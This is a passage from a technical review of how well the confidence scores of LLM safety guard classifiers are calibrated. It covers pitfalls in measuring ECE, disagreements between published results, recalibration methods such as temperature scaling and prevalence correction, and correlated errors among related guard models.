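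A perfectly calibrated guard can still have a high ECE when ECE is calculated separately for safe and unsafe items. If a guard gives 100 items an unsafe score of 0.90 and 90 of them are unsafe, its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE is 0.10 on the unsafe items and 0.90 on the safe ones. Separate ECEs can show the direction of a guard's confident errors, but they don't test whether its stated probabilities are accurate.

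### Bins and small samples

The evaluator chooses the number of bins, and wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose 50 verdicts have a confidence of 0.92 and all are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.98 and 45 are right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero. In two separate bins, each gap is 8 points and ECE is 8%. The problem is greatest for guards that put most of their verdicts in the top bin. In a task with two labels, confidence in the chosen label is never below 50%, so at most eight of the 15 bins that Liu and colleagues used can hold any verdicts.

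To check whether the choice of bins affects ECE, one can repeat the calculation with bins that each hold the same number of items. Hu did so with ten bins, and no model's ECE changed by more than 0.003. The choice of bins made little difference in that test, where the sample was large and most of the models were badly miscalibrated.

Splitting the same data into more bins leaves fewer items in each, so the accuracy measured in each bin is noisier. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard has 25 verdicts in one bin, all at 90% confidence. On average, 22.5 of them would be right, but a given sample might have 21 or 24. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 points between confidence and accuracy. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated guard that judged 200 items, with its verdicts spread evenly over eight bins from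 50% to 100%, would still show an ECE of around 6%.

This upward bias affects well-calibrated guards more than poorly calibrated ones. If the true gap in a bin is 30 points, chance can raise or lower the measured gap, so the average stays close to 30, but if the true gap is zero, chance can only raise it. Small test sets therefore tend to understate the difference between the two kinds of guard. Using four times as many items roughly halves the gap due to chance.

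Ranking models by ECE also takes more data than ranking them by F1. Hu repeatedly drew smaller samples and compared the resulting rankings of five general-purpose models with the full ranking. With 50 items per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.99 for F1 and 0.87 for ECE. At 150 items, the ECE correlation was still only 0.95. Removing one whole benchmark, Aegis, lowered the ECE correlation to 0.70 but left the F1 ranking unchanged. With only five models, a few changes in rank are enough to produce that drop.

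To reduce the bias, Hu pooled all seven benchmarks before calculating ECE. But when benchmarks are pooled, overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the five ranked models, 0.127 against 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B, but the averages of their seven separate ECEs are nearly equal, at 0.172 for OLMo and 0.171 for Gemma. OLMo's ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. A table of pooled ECEs should therefore come with the ECE for each benchmark.

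Confidence intervals also help when comparing models. Hu resampled the items 2,000 times and got ECE intervals of 17.5% to 21.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17.5% to 22.2% for Mistral-7B. The intervals are nearly the same, so there is no reason to rank either model above the other on ECE. Resampling shows how much ECE varies by chance, but it doesn't remove the upward bias.

### Test sets with only one kind of item

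Liu and colleagues appear to have done the first broad audit of guard calibration, which they released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025. They tested nine guards on 12 datasets: seven of prompts, four of responses, and one of jailbreak attacks paired with responses. Six of the guards can judge prompts, while the other three judge only responses. Those three are MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project that researchers use to count successful attacks.

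WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. They conclude that guards tend to be overconfident, although in their appendix they make an exception for MD-Judge and both versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard (Defensive and Permissive).

Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain no safe prompts. On such a set, a guard that confidently flags everything has an ECE near zero, and a guard that confidently misses harmful prompts has an ECE close to its miss rate. The middle column of the next table excludes these two sets and is calculated here from the published figures.

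| Guard | ECE, all seven prompt sets | ECE, five mixed prompt sets | ECE, four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8% |
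| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |

On the mixed sets, Aegis Permissive moves from third place to first, and the spread between the best and worst guards shrinks from 14 points to 5. Most of the original spread came from the HarmBench prompts, where Aegis Permissive had an ECE of 59.4% and WildGuard 6.3%. Aegis Permissive most likely missed more than half of those prompts. Missing them is a weakness if the operator wants them blocked, but recall would show it more clearly. Some of the misses may also come from a difference in policy, since HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text.

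MD-Judge's first place on responses is better supported, because all four response sets contain both safe and unsafe items and MD-Judge had the lowest ECE on three of them.

A set with only safe items causes the opposite problem. Lek and colleagues include PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Across their seven test sets, their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%, followed by Llama Guard 3 with 9.5% and WildGuard with 10.9%. Without PHTest, the averages were 7.7% for LLaDA-Guard, 8.8% for WildGuard and 9.8% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 therefore dropped from second to fifth among the 13 guards.

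LLaDA-Guard stays in first place either way, and it also had the best Brier score and log loss, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven individual test sets. Lek and colleagues developed LLaDA-Guard themselves, so an independent replication would be useful. The largest Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC of any guard, 94.1%, but ranked eighth on ECE, at 13.8%, which shows why they measured calibration as well.

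Calibration also depends on the share of unsafe items in a set that contains both safe and unsafe ones. If a guard is well calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe, 90% of the items with an unsafe score of 0.90 are unsafe. In traffic where 1% of messages are unsafe, only about 8% of the messages with that score would be unsafe, assuming that the safe and unsafe messages are otherwise like those in the test set. *Safety-Flag* has a balanced test set, and LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common, so neither result shows that a guard's scores would be well calibrated in ordinary traffic.

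Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbreak prompts, and they present it as a strong classifier with unreliable confidence. Most of that ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at most 13.4%, and overconfident bins can't add more to ECE than the errors they contain, so underconfidence must account for at least 21 of the 34.9 points.

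That much underconfidence would be surprising in a guard that Liu and colleagues list among the overconfident ones. It would require a large share of correct verdicts at a confidence not far above 50%. The F1 and the ECE may also come from different calculations. Until someone repeats the test, the two figures together are weak evidence that WildGuard is overconfident under attack.

### One guard with several published ECEs

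Different teams have published very different ECEs for the same guard on the same benchmark. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) as the starting point for their own guard. The ECEs they report are far lower than those Lek and colleagues report for the same model.

| Guard | Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
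|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | – |
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | – |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | OpenAI Moderation | – | 28.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | ToxicChat | – | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | BeaverTails | – | 10.5% | 2.1% |

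The two ECEs for Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation differ by 24 points, while the average ECEs of the best and worst of Lek and colleagues' 13 guards differ by only 17 points. Comparing guards using ECEs from different papers could therefore produce almost any ranking.

The label rule probably explains part of the difference for Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues used strict mode and measured an F1 of 66 on OpenAI Moderation. Pham and colleagues report 79, which suggests they used loose mode there. More errors usually mean a higher ECE. But on BeaverTails the ECEs still differ by a factor of five, even though the F1 scores are almost the same, 86.4 and 86.0. Something else must have changed, such as how the teams turned three labels into one score.

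Liu and colleagues' figures for the two older guards are 1.6 to 2.5 times as high as Lek and colleagues'. The F1 that Lek and colleagues measured for WildGuard on ToxicChat implies an error rate of at most about 11%, so an ECE of 19.8% again looks too high for an overconfident guard. A different prompt template could explain the mismatch, since it would change the verdicts as well as the scores.

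A larger difference comes when one team reads confidence from token probabilities and another asks the model to state a number. Hu recorded both for the general-purpose models, which had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 with each verdict.

| Model | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.6% |
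| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 18.9% |

Every model has a lower ECE when it is computed from stated confidence rather than token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B swap ranks between the two measures, while Llama-3.1-8B has the highest ECE on both. But an evaluator who used stated confidence for Llama-3.1-8B and token probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B would find Llama slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 18.9% compared with 19.5%.

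This problem is hard to avoid with commercial models that don't return token probabilities. Hu left the ECE of gpt-5.4-mini blank for that reason, and Pham and colleagues did the same for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving the entry blank is better than reporting an ECE computed from a different kind of confidence than the others in the column.

Stated confidence is also less useful for finding mistakes, despite its lower ECE. If an operator reviews the least confident verdicts first, ranking them by token probability leaves fewer errors than ranking them by stated confidence in all six of Hu's general-purpose models.

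The kind of input can also reverse a ranking. Pham and colleagues tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on texts with a custom safety policy. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained to detect policy violations, was better calibrated than the 4B Qwen3Guard on one of the policy benchmarks, with an ECE of 8.2% compared with 15.4%. It was worse on the agent records, with an ECE of 45.0% compared with 35.0%. Every publicly available guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks.

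Small changes in wording can shift a guard's confidence. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, compared scores for chatbot responses that meant the same thing. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. They also had a language model paraphrase responses and check that the meaning had stayed the same. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 (8B) had confidently classified as unsafe, but for only 0.25% of those it had confidently classified as safe.

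A small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some of these reversals may reflect a real change in meaning. But calibration is measured over a group of items, so a guard can be right on 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence and still reverse any one of them when a user rephrases the text. Calibration and consistency across paraphrases seem to be connected, though, since training guards to score paraphrases alike also lowered their ECE by up to 40%.

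### What a lower ECE is worth

A guard can have a low ECE and still detect harmful items very poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of Hu's five ranked models, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. It was wrong on 32% of all items, almost twice as often as Gemma-2-9B. OLMo still had the lower ECE because its confidence averaged only about 80%, while Gemma's averaged above 99%.

OLMo's confidence scores were lower, but no more useful for deciding which verdicts a human should review. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts for a human, the error rate on the remaining half was 25% for OLMo and 8% for Gemma. OLMo's scores gave a more accurate estimate of its overall error rate than Gemma's did, but were much worse at identifying which verdicts were wrong.

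OLMo's high miss rate depends partly on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters labeling the two answer options, OLMo's miss rate on the Ethics benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, and the share of benign items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. The example is good evidence that ECE and recall can diverge, but it doesn't show that OLMo is a cautious or lenient moderator in general.

Hu's comparison of the four guards is closer to what an operator needs, because all four judged the same items and Hu took each guard's confidence from its verdict tokens. The comparison leaves out the Ethics benchmark, which requires moral judgments that guards aren't built to make.

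| System | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

Aegis has the lowest ECE, but WildGuard makes fewer errors of both kinds. On these figures, an operator who only blocks or allows messages at the default setting should prefer WildGuard. Aegis might be the better choice for an operator who uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how many harmful messages got through last week. But its lead of 1.6 points in ECE is small for a test of this size, and both guards' training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

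ShieldGemma's high ECE comes mostly from its misses. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so it lets through many items that the benchmarks label as harmful. Confident misses raise ECE, even though the guard may be well calibrated for the harms it was built to detect. Scaling a guard's scores after training could lower its ECE but wouldn't by itself make it catch harms outside its policy.

Some guards differ consistently enough to be ranked. WildGuard had a lower ECE than Llama Guard 3 in *Safety-Flag*, in Liu and colleagues' averages for both prompts and responses, and in Lek and colleagues' average once PHTest is left out. The order held even though the teams used different items and got different absolute values. The exception is PHTest, where WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%. WildGuard is probably the better calibrated of the two for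 mixed traffic, but probably not for an application whose users often ask harmless questions about dangerous-sounding subjects.

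## Can recalibration put different guard families on a common scale?

Recalibration adjusts a guard's scores after training to match observed frequencies. It can put guards from different families on a common scale for one kind of text if the evaluator fits each guard's scores on labelled examples of that text. The scale often does not hold for other kinds of text, and none of the usual methods makes a guard better at separating safe items from unsafe ones.

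### Five ways to adjust a score

With $g = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$ for the gap between a guard's two verdict logits, the unsafe score is $s = \sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Temperature scaling divides that gap by a single positive number $T$:

$$s' = \sigma(g/T)$$

The evaluator picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled items. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a gap of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3 and the score falls from 0.99 to 0.91.

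Dividing the gap by a positive number never changes its sign, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The guard's confidence in its verdict depends on the size of the gap, and dividing every gap by the same $T$ keeps them in the same order of size, so the ranking of items by confidence doesn't change either. Verdicts at other thresholds can change. An operator who blocks everything above 0.95 would block the example item before scaling and allow it afterwards, unless they also adjust the threshold.

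Platt scaling adds a second number:

$$s' = \sigma(a\,g + b)$$

The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ on labelled items by the same criterion. Temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Because $b$ shifts every score in the same direction, it can change verdicts. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the score of an item with a gap of −1 rises from 0.27 to 0.62, which changes its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

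Isotonic regression sorts the labelled items by unsafe score and fits the closest step function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming a fixed formula. Suppose there are ten items at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 2, 5, 4 and 9 are unsafe. The share of unsafe items drops between 0.7 and 0.8, so the method merges those two groups, in which 9 of 20 items are unsafe. The new scores are 0.20, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and the verdict changes for the first three groups. Isotonic regression needs more labelled data than the other two methods because each step is estimated only from the items inside it.

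Contextual calibration needs no labels. The evaluator gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and records the unsafe score $s_0$. The evaluator then divides the guard's probability of "unsafe" by $s_0$ and its probability of "safe" by $1 - s_0$, and rescales the two so that they add up to one. This is equivalent to subtracting the blank input's gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits from every other input's gap. The new score is above 0.5 exactly when the old one was above $s_0$, so with a threshold of 0.5, a guard that gives a blank prompt 0.1 will now flag everything it used to score above 0.1.

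Batch calibration works the same way, except that $s_0$ is the guard's average unsafe score over a batch of unlabelled items from the data it has to classify.

| Method | Data needed | Can verdicts at 0.5 change? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled items | No |
| Platt scaling | Labelled items | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled items, preferably many | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | One blank input | Yes |
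| Batch calibration | Unlabelled items from the target data | Yes |

None of the five corrections reverses the order of two items by unsafe score, as long as $a$ is positive and both items get the same correction. Recall at a matched false-positive rate and the area under the precision-recall curve therefore stay the same, apart from the effect of ties that isotonic regression creates. A guard that ranks low on those measures will still rank low after recalibration.

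### Fitting and testing on the same pool

For each of the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, split them at random into two halves, fitted a temperature on one half and measured ECE on the other. The table gives averages over 20 such splits.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
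| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures are large. At $T = 9$, a verdict that Llama-3.1-8B gave with 99.99% confidence drops to about 73%.

Mistral-7B moved from fifth place to first, but the top five models are now within 1.6 points of one another, and each model's ECE varied by 1.0 to 1.5 points between splits. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of almost 3% on a test half of about 700 items. Recalibrating each model with a single number removed most of the difference in calibration among these five without changing their error rates.

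Hu rescaled only the general-purpose models, so the four guards in *Safety-Flag* have no equivalent figures.

### Fitting on one dataset and testing on others

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on guards from 2024 and earlier and got much weaker results. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe prompts are worded like unsafe ones, and applied it to all their other datasets. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. That overstates the benefit because the average includes XSTest, and without XSTest it fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

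The next table averages the published ECEs over four prompt sets: OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuardMix. It leaves out the other three, which are XSTest and the two sets that contain only unsafe prompts. The second column is the unsafe score each guard gave to a prompt consisting of a single space.

| Guard | Score for a blank prompt | Raw ECE | Temperature from XSTest | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
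|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 22.8% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.706 | 18.8% | 20.0% | 14.9% | 21.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.469 | 14.8% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 35.7% | 22.4% |

The temperatures from XSTest had little effect on calibration overall, and they made it worse for both Aegis guards. Aegis Permissive's ECE on ToxicChat rose from 8.2% to 14.9% after scaling, probably because a temperature suited to XSTest left it underconfident on ToxicChat.

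The contrast with *Safety-Flag* is most likely due mainly to the fitting data. Hu's two halves came from the same seven benchmarks and had the same balance of safe and unsafe items. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to sets with different prompts and a different share of unsafe items, which is 44% in XSTest compared with 13% in ToxicChat.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation, because it changed only the fitting data. They fitted new temperatures on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training split and tested them on WildGuardMix's test prompts. Llama Guard's ECE on those prompts was 28.6% before scaling, 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and 19.9% with the WildGuardMix temperature. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 20.5%, 20.4% and 16.4%. On responses, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while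 the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

An ECE of 19.9% is still high, so mismatched data can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause is that Liu and colleagues searched only temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six models needed higher temperatures.

Llama Guard also makes lopsided errors on these prompts. According to the published error rates, it missed 61% of the unsafe prompts but flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. About 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were therefore right, compared with 67% of its "safe" verdicts. Temperature scaling lowers confidence in both verdicts by the same rule, but only the "safe" verdicts need a large reduction. Platt scaling could treat the two differently, but it would change some verdicts.

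### Corrections without labelled data

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts when no labelled data are available. It lowered the average ECE across the seven prompt sets for five of the six guards. But on the four sets in the table, it clearly helped only Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive. Much of the improvement for the other guards came from the two sets without safe prompts, where flagging more text can only help.

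WildGuard is the most extreme case. It gave the blank prompt an unsafe score of 0.005, so after the correction it flagged every prompt it had originally scored above 0.005. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, which are all unsafe, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe. Its average ECE over all seven sets rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Contextual calibration moved the flagging threshold for Aegis Defensive in the other direction, from 0.5 up to 0.71, because this guard gave the blank prompt a score of 0.71. Its ECE then came within 2.3 points of the raw ECE of Aegis Permissive on all seven sets. NVIDIA released the two as separate products with different strictness, and the correction removed much of that difference. If an evaluator applies the correction to a whole table, the results may describe versions of the guards that no one has released.

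Contextual calibration did worse on responses. It raised the average ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on responses before any correction, from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor guide to a guard's bias when the real input is a long exchange between a user and a chatbot.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE over the seven prompt sets for all six guards. Because it moves the threshold to the guard's own average score, it tends to flag a middling share of any batch, which does little harm when the batch is fairly balanced between safe and unsafe prompts. On WildGuardMix, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, it lowered the ECE of Aegis Permissive from 12.6% to 6.9%. On ToxicChat it raised the same guard's ECE from 8.2% to 27.9%, and on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, from 16.5% to 43.5%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that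 differences in the prevalence of unsafe prompts cause this.

### Transfer to unfamiliar text

Operators usually have labelled benchmarks but no labelled traffic, so a correction fitted on known datasets needs to work on an unfamiliar one. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests this with 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. It uses separate "correctness models" that take the input and a guard's verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict is right. This provides a confidence score even for a commercial guard that returns only a verdict.

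In each round, Faulkner and colleagues held out one dataset. For the correctness models they made by fine-tuning language models, they set aside a quarter of the remaining data for recalibration, fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on it, and applied each one unchanged to the held-out dataset. This leave-one-dataset-out design is a good way to test guards because the correction never uses labels from the target data.

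The published results cover only the raw probabilities, so they don't show how much the three corrections helped. The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE on the held-out datasets of 20.6% to 35.4%, depending on the guard and the correctness model. The scores were more reliable for ranking verdicts. The best correctness model, built on Phi-4, had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.73 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise operators to use the scores to choose which verdicts to review, not to estimate accuracy in production.

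These ECEs measure the calibration of the correctness models, not of the three guards they assess (Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard). In a comparison of guard families, such scores would reflect both the guard's quality and that of the model assessing it.

Scores can also rank texts in the wrong order when the text is different enough. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that judge whether a described action breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their own detector uses a language model's internal activations. They average the activations for compliant texts and for violating texts, take the difference between the two averages as a direction, and score a new text by how far its activations point in that direction.

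A direction fitted on four compliance datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on seven safety benchmarks, with none above 0.60. Fitting on safety data and testing on the compliance datasets gave a mean of 0.476. Finance (0.294) and law (0.314) were well below chance, so violations in those datasets tended to look more compliant than the compliant cases did. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it preserves the order of the scores. Platt scaling could reverse the order with a negative $a$, but labelled data from the new domain is needed to learn that $a$ should be negative.

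Smaller changes of domain damaged the ranking less. When Sadhu and colleagues held out only one dataset and kept related ones in the fitting data, mean AUROC was 0.728. Even then, using one fixed threshold across domains produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. The numerical scale no longer worked, though the ranking was still somewhat useful. This is indirect evidence about guards, because the detector is not a guard model and AUROC doesn't measure calibration. It suggests that an evaluator should check the ranking on new text before trying to correct the scale.

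### Correcting scores for rare unsafe messages

A change in prevalence is easier to handle because the correction follows from Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, a score of 0.90 is well calibrated on a balanced test set. If that set has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, and 100 items score 0.90, then 90 of those 100 are unsafe and 10 are safe. So 9% of all unsafe items and 1% of all safe items get that score.

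If 1% of 100,000 traffic messages are unsafe, the same shares mean that 90 unsafe messages and 990 safe ones score 0.90, so only 8.3% of the messages with that score are unsafe.

With $\pi$ for the prevalence in the test set and $\pi'$ for the prevalence in traffic, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For a balanced test set and traffic with 1% unsafe messages, the last factor is 1/99. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.50, and 0.999 becomes 0.91. The correction subtracts 4.6 from every logit gap, so it has the form of Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -4.6$. It can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it keeps the items in the same order.

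Temperature scaling can't put different guard families on a common scale, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. Batch calibration shifts the threshold for flagging a message in the wrong direction. When unsafe messages are rare, the guard's average score is low, so batch calibration lowers the threshold and flags more messages, even though their rarity makes each flag less likely to be correct.

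The prevalence correction makes sense only if the scores are already well calibrated on the test set. Suppose a guard gives an item 0.99 but needs a temperature of 2. The scaled score is 0.91, which the correction turns into about 0.09. Without temperature scaling, the correction would give 0.50, more than five times the correct value.

The operator also has to know the prevalence in traffic, which means labelling a random sample. If 10 of 1,000 sampled messages are unsafe, the true share is still uncertain enough that a score of 0.90 could mean anything from a 4% to a 14% chance that a message is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the safe messages in traffic resemble those in the test set. If the test set contains many borderline safe items, safe messages in ordinary traffic will probably get high scores less often than those items do, and the corrected figure will be too low.

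### Comparing guards after recalibration

Every guard in a table should get the same labelled fitting data and method. Sadhu and colleagues show how much this can matter. They ran four guards and a general-purpose model as a judge on cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy. They then reset each threshold with the same labelled data, first using ten pairs of compliant and violating cases, then all the data set aside for fitting.

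| System | F1 at default threshold | F1 with ten pairs | F1 with all fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| General-purpose judge (8B) | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |

Llama Guard 3 had the highest F1 of the four guards at the default thresholds and the lowest after all four were recalibrated on the same ten pairs. Recalibrating any one of the other three alone would have given it the highest F1 by a wide margin.

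The judge's F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.748 after a correction based on ten pairs, so correcting with very few examples can be worse than not correcting at all. That is one reason to print raw and recalibrated figures side by side. Another is that the raw figure describes the guard as its developer ships it, while the recalibrated one describes what an operator with labelled data could get out of it. Printing the fitted temperature as well lets readers see how overconfident the guard was.

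Recalibrating one model family but not the others can reverse their ranking. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated of the six general-purpose models, to 11.8%, lower than the raw ECE of any of the other five. A developer who published that figure next to the competitors' raw ones could claim to have the best-calibrated model of the six, even though it is still the worst calibrated when all six are rescaled.

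The same caution applies to comparing guards with general-purpose models. The guards' lower average ECE in *Safety-Flag* is based on raw scores for both groups. Rescaling only the general-purpose models would bring most of them below the 7.6% ECE of Aegis, the best-calibrated guard in that test, although the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same items. It is unclear whether the guards would still have the lower average ECE if they were rescaled too.

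The items used for fitting must also stay out of the test. The problem is clearest with isotonic regression, where each step equals the share of unsafe fitting items within it. On the fitting data, ECE binned by unsafe score is therefore exactly zero when the bins follow the steps, however poor the guard is. A random split of one benchmark avoids this problem, but it tests the correction only on text similar to the fitting data. To support claims about new traffic, an evaluator should also report a figure from a dataset not used for fitting, as in the leave-one-dataset-out design.

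## How does grouping by family change the conclusions drawn from a table of guards?

Grouping by family rarely changes which guard comes first. It mostly affects claims about the table as a whole, such as how good guards are on average, whether one developer does better than another, and whether small guards beat large ones. A table with one row per guard gives the most weight to whichever developer released the most guards. It also makes readers more likely to count related guards as separate evidence.

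### Why related guards are not independent evidence

Guards in one family often start from the same pretrained weights, or from base models trained on much the same text, so the same phrase can cause errors in several of them. Developers also tend to reuse safety training data, including its labelling mistakes, from one release to the next. The guards usually share a label policy too, so every size of ShieldGemma will tend to miss harms outside its narrow policy.

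Some guards are even more closely related. Alibaba-AAIG made its 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard by distillation, training it to reproduce the output probabilities of the 8B version. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, the two average an F1 of 82.5 and 82.8 on ten sets of prompts. The second result adds little evidence that the approach works, because one guard was trained to imitate the other. Both are built on Qwen3, as are Alibaba's three Qwen3Guard models. These five guards fill eight of the table's 16 rows, since each Qwen3Guard appears in both strict and loose mode. PolyGuard comes third in the table but second among families, because only the two YuFeng-XGuard models are ahead of it.

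A formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence related guards provide. Suppose a table has $n$ guards in families of $m$. Every guard's score has variance $\sigma^2$, scores within a family have correlation $\rho$, and different families are independent. The sum of one family's scores has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Adding up the $n/m$ families and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

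$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent guards would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the table is worth only as many independent guards as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 12 guards in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.6, this effective sample size is 12 ÷ 2.2, or about 5.5. It would be 12 with no correlation and 4 with perfect correlation.

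The right $\rho$ depends on what the evaluator is averaging. It measures how similar family members' scores are when the evaluator takes a mean score over guards, and the extent to which family members make mistakes on the same messages when guards vote on one message.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Random choice would give 13%. The leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the developer effect was only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed.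 Grouping by family therefore captures some of the dependence between models but misses much of it.

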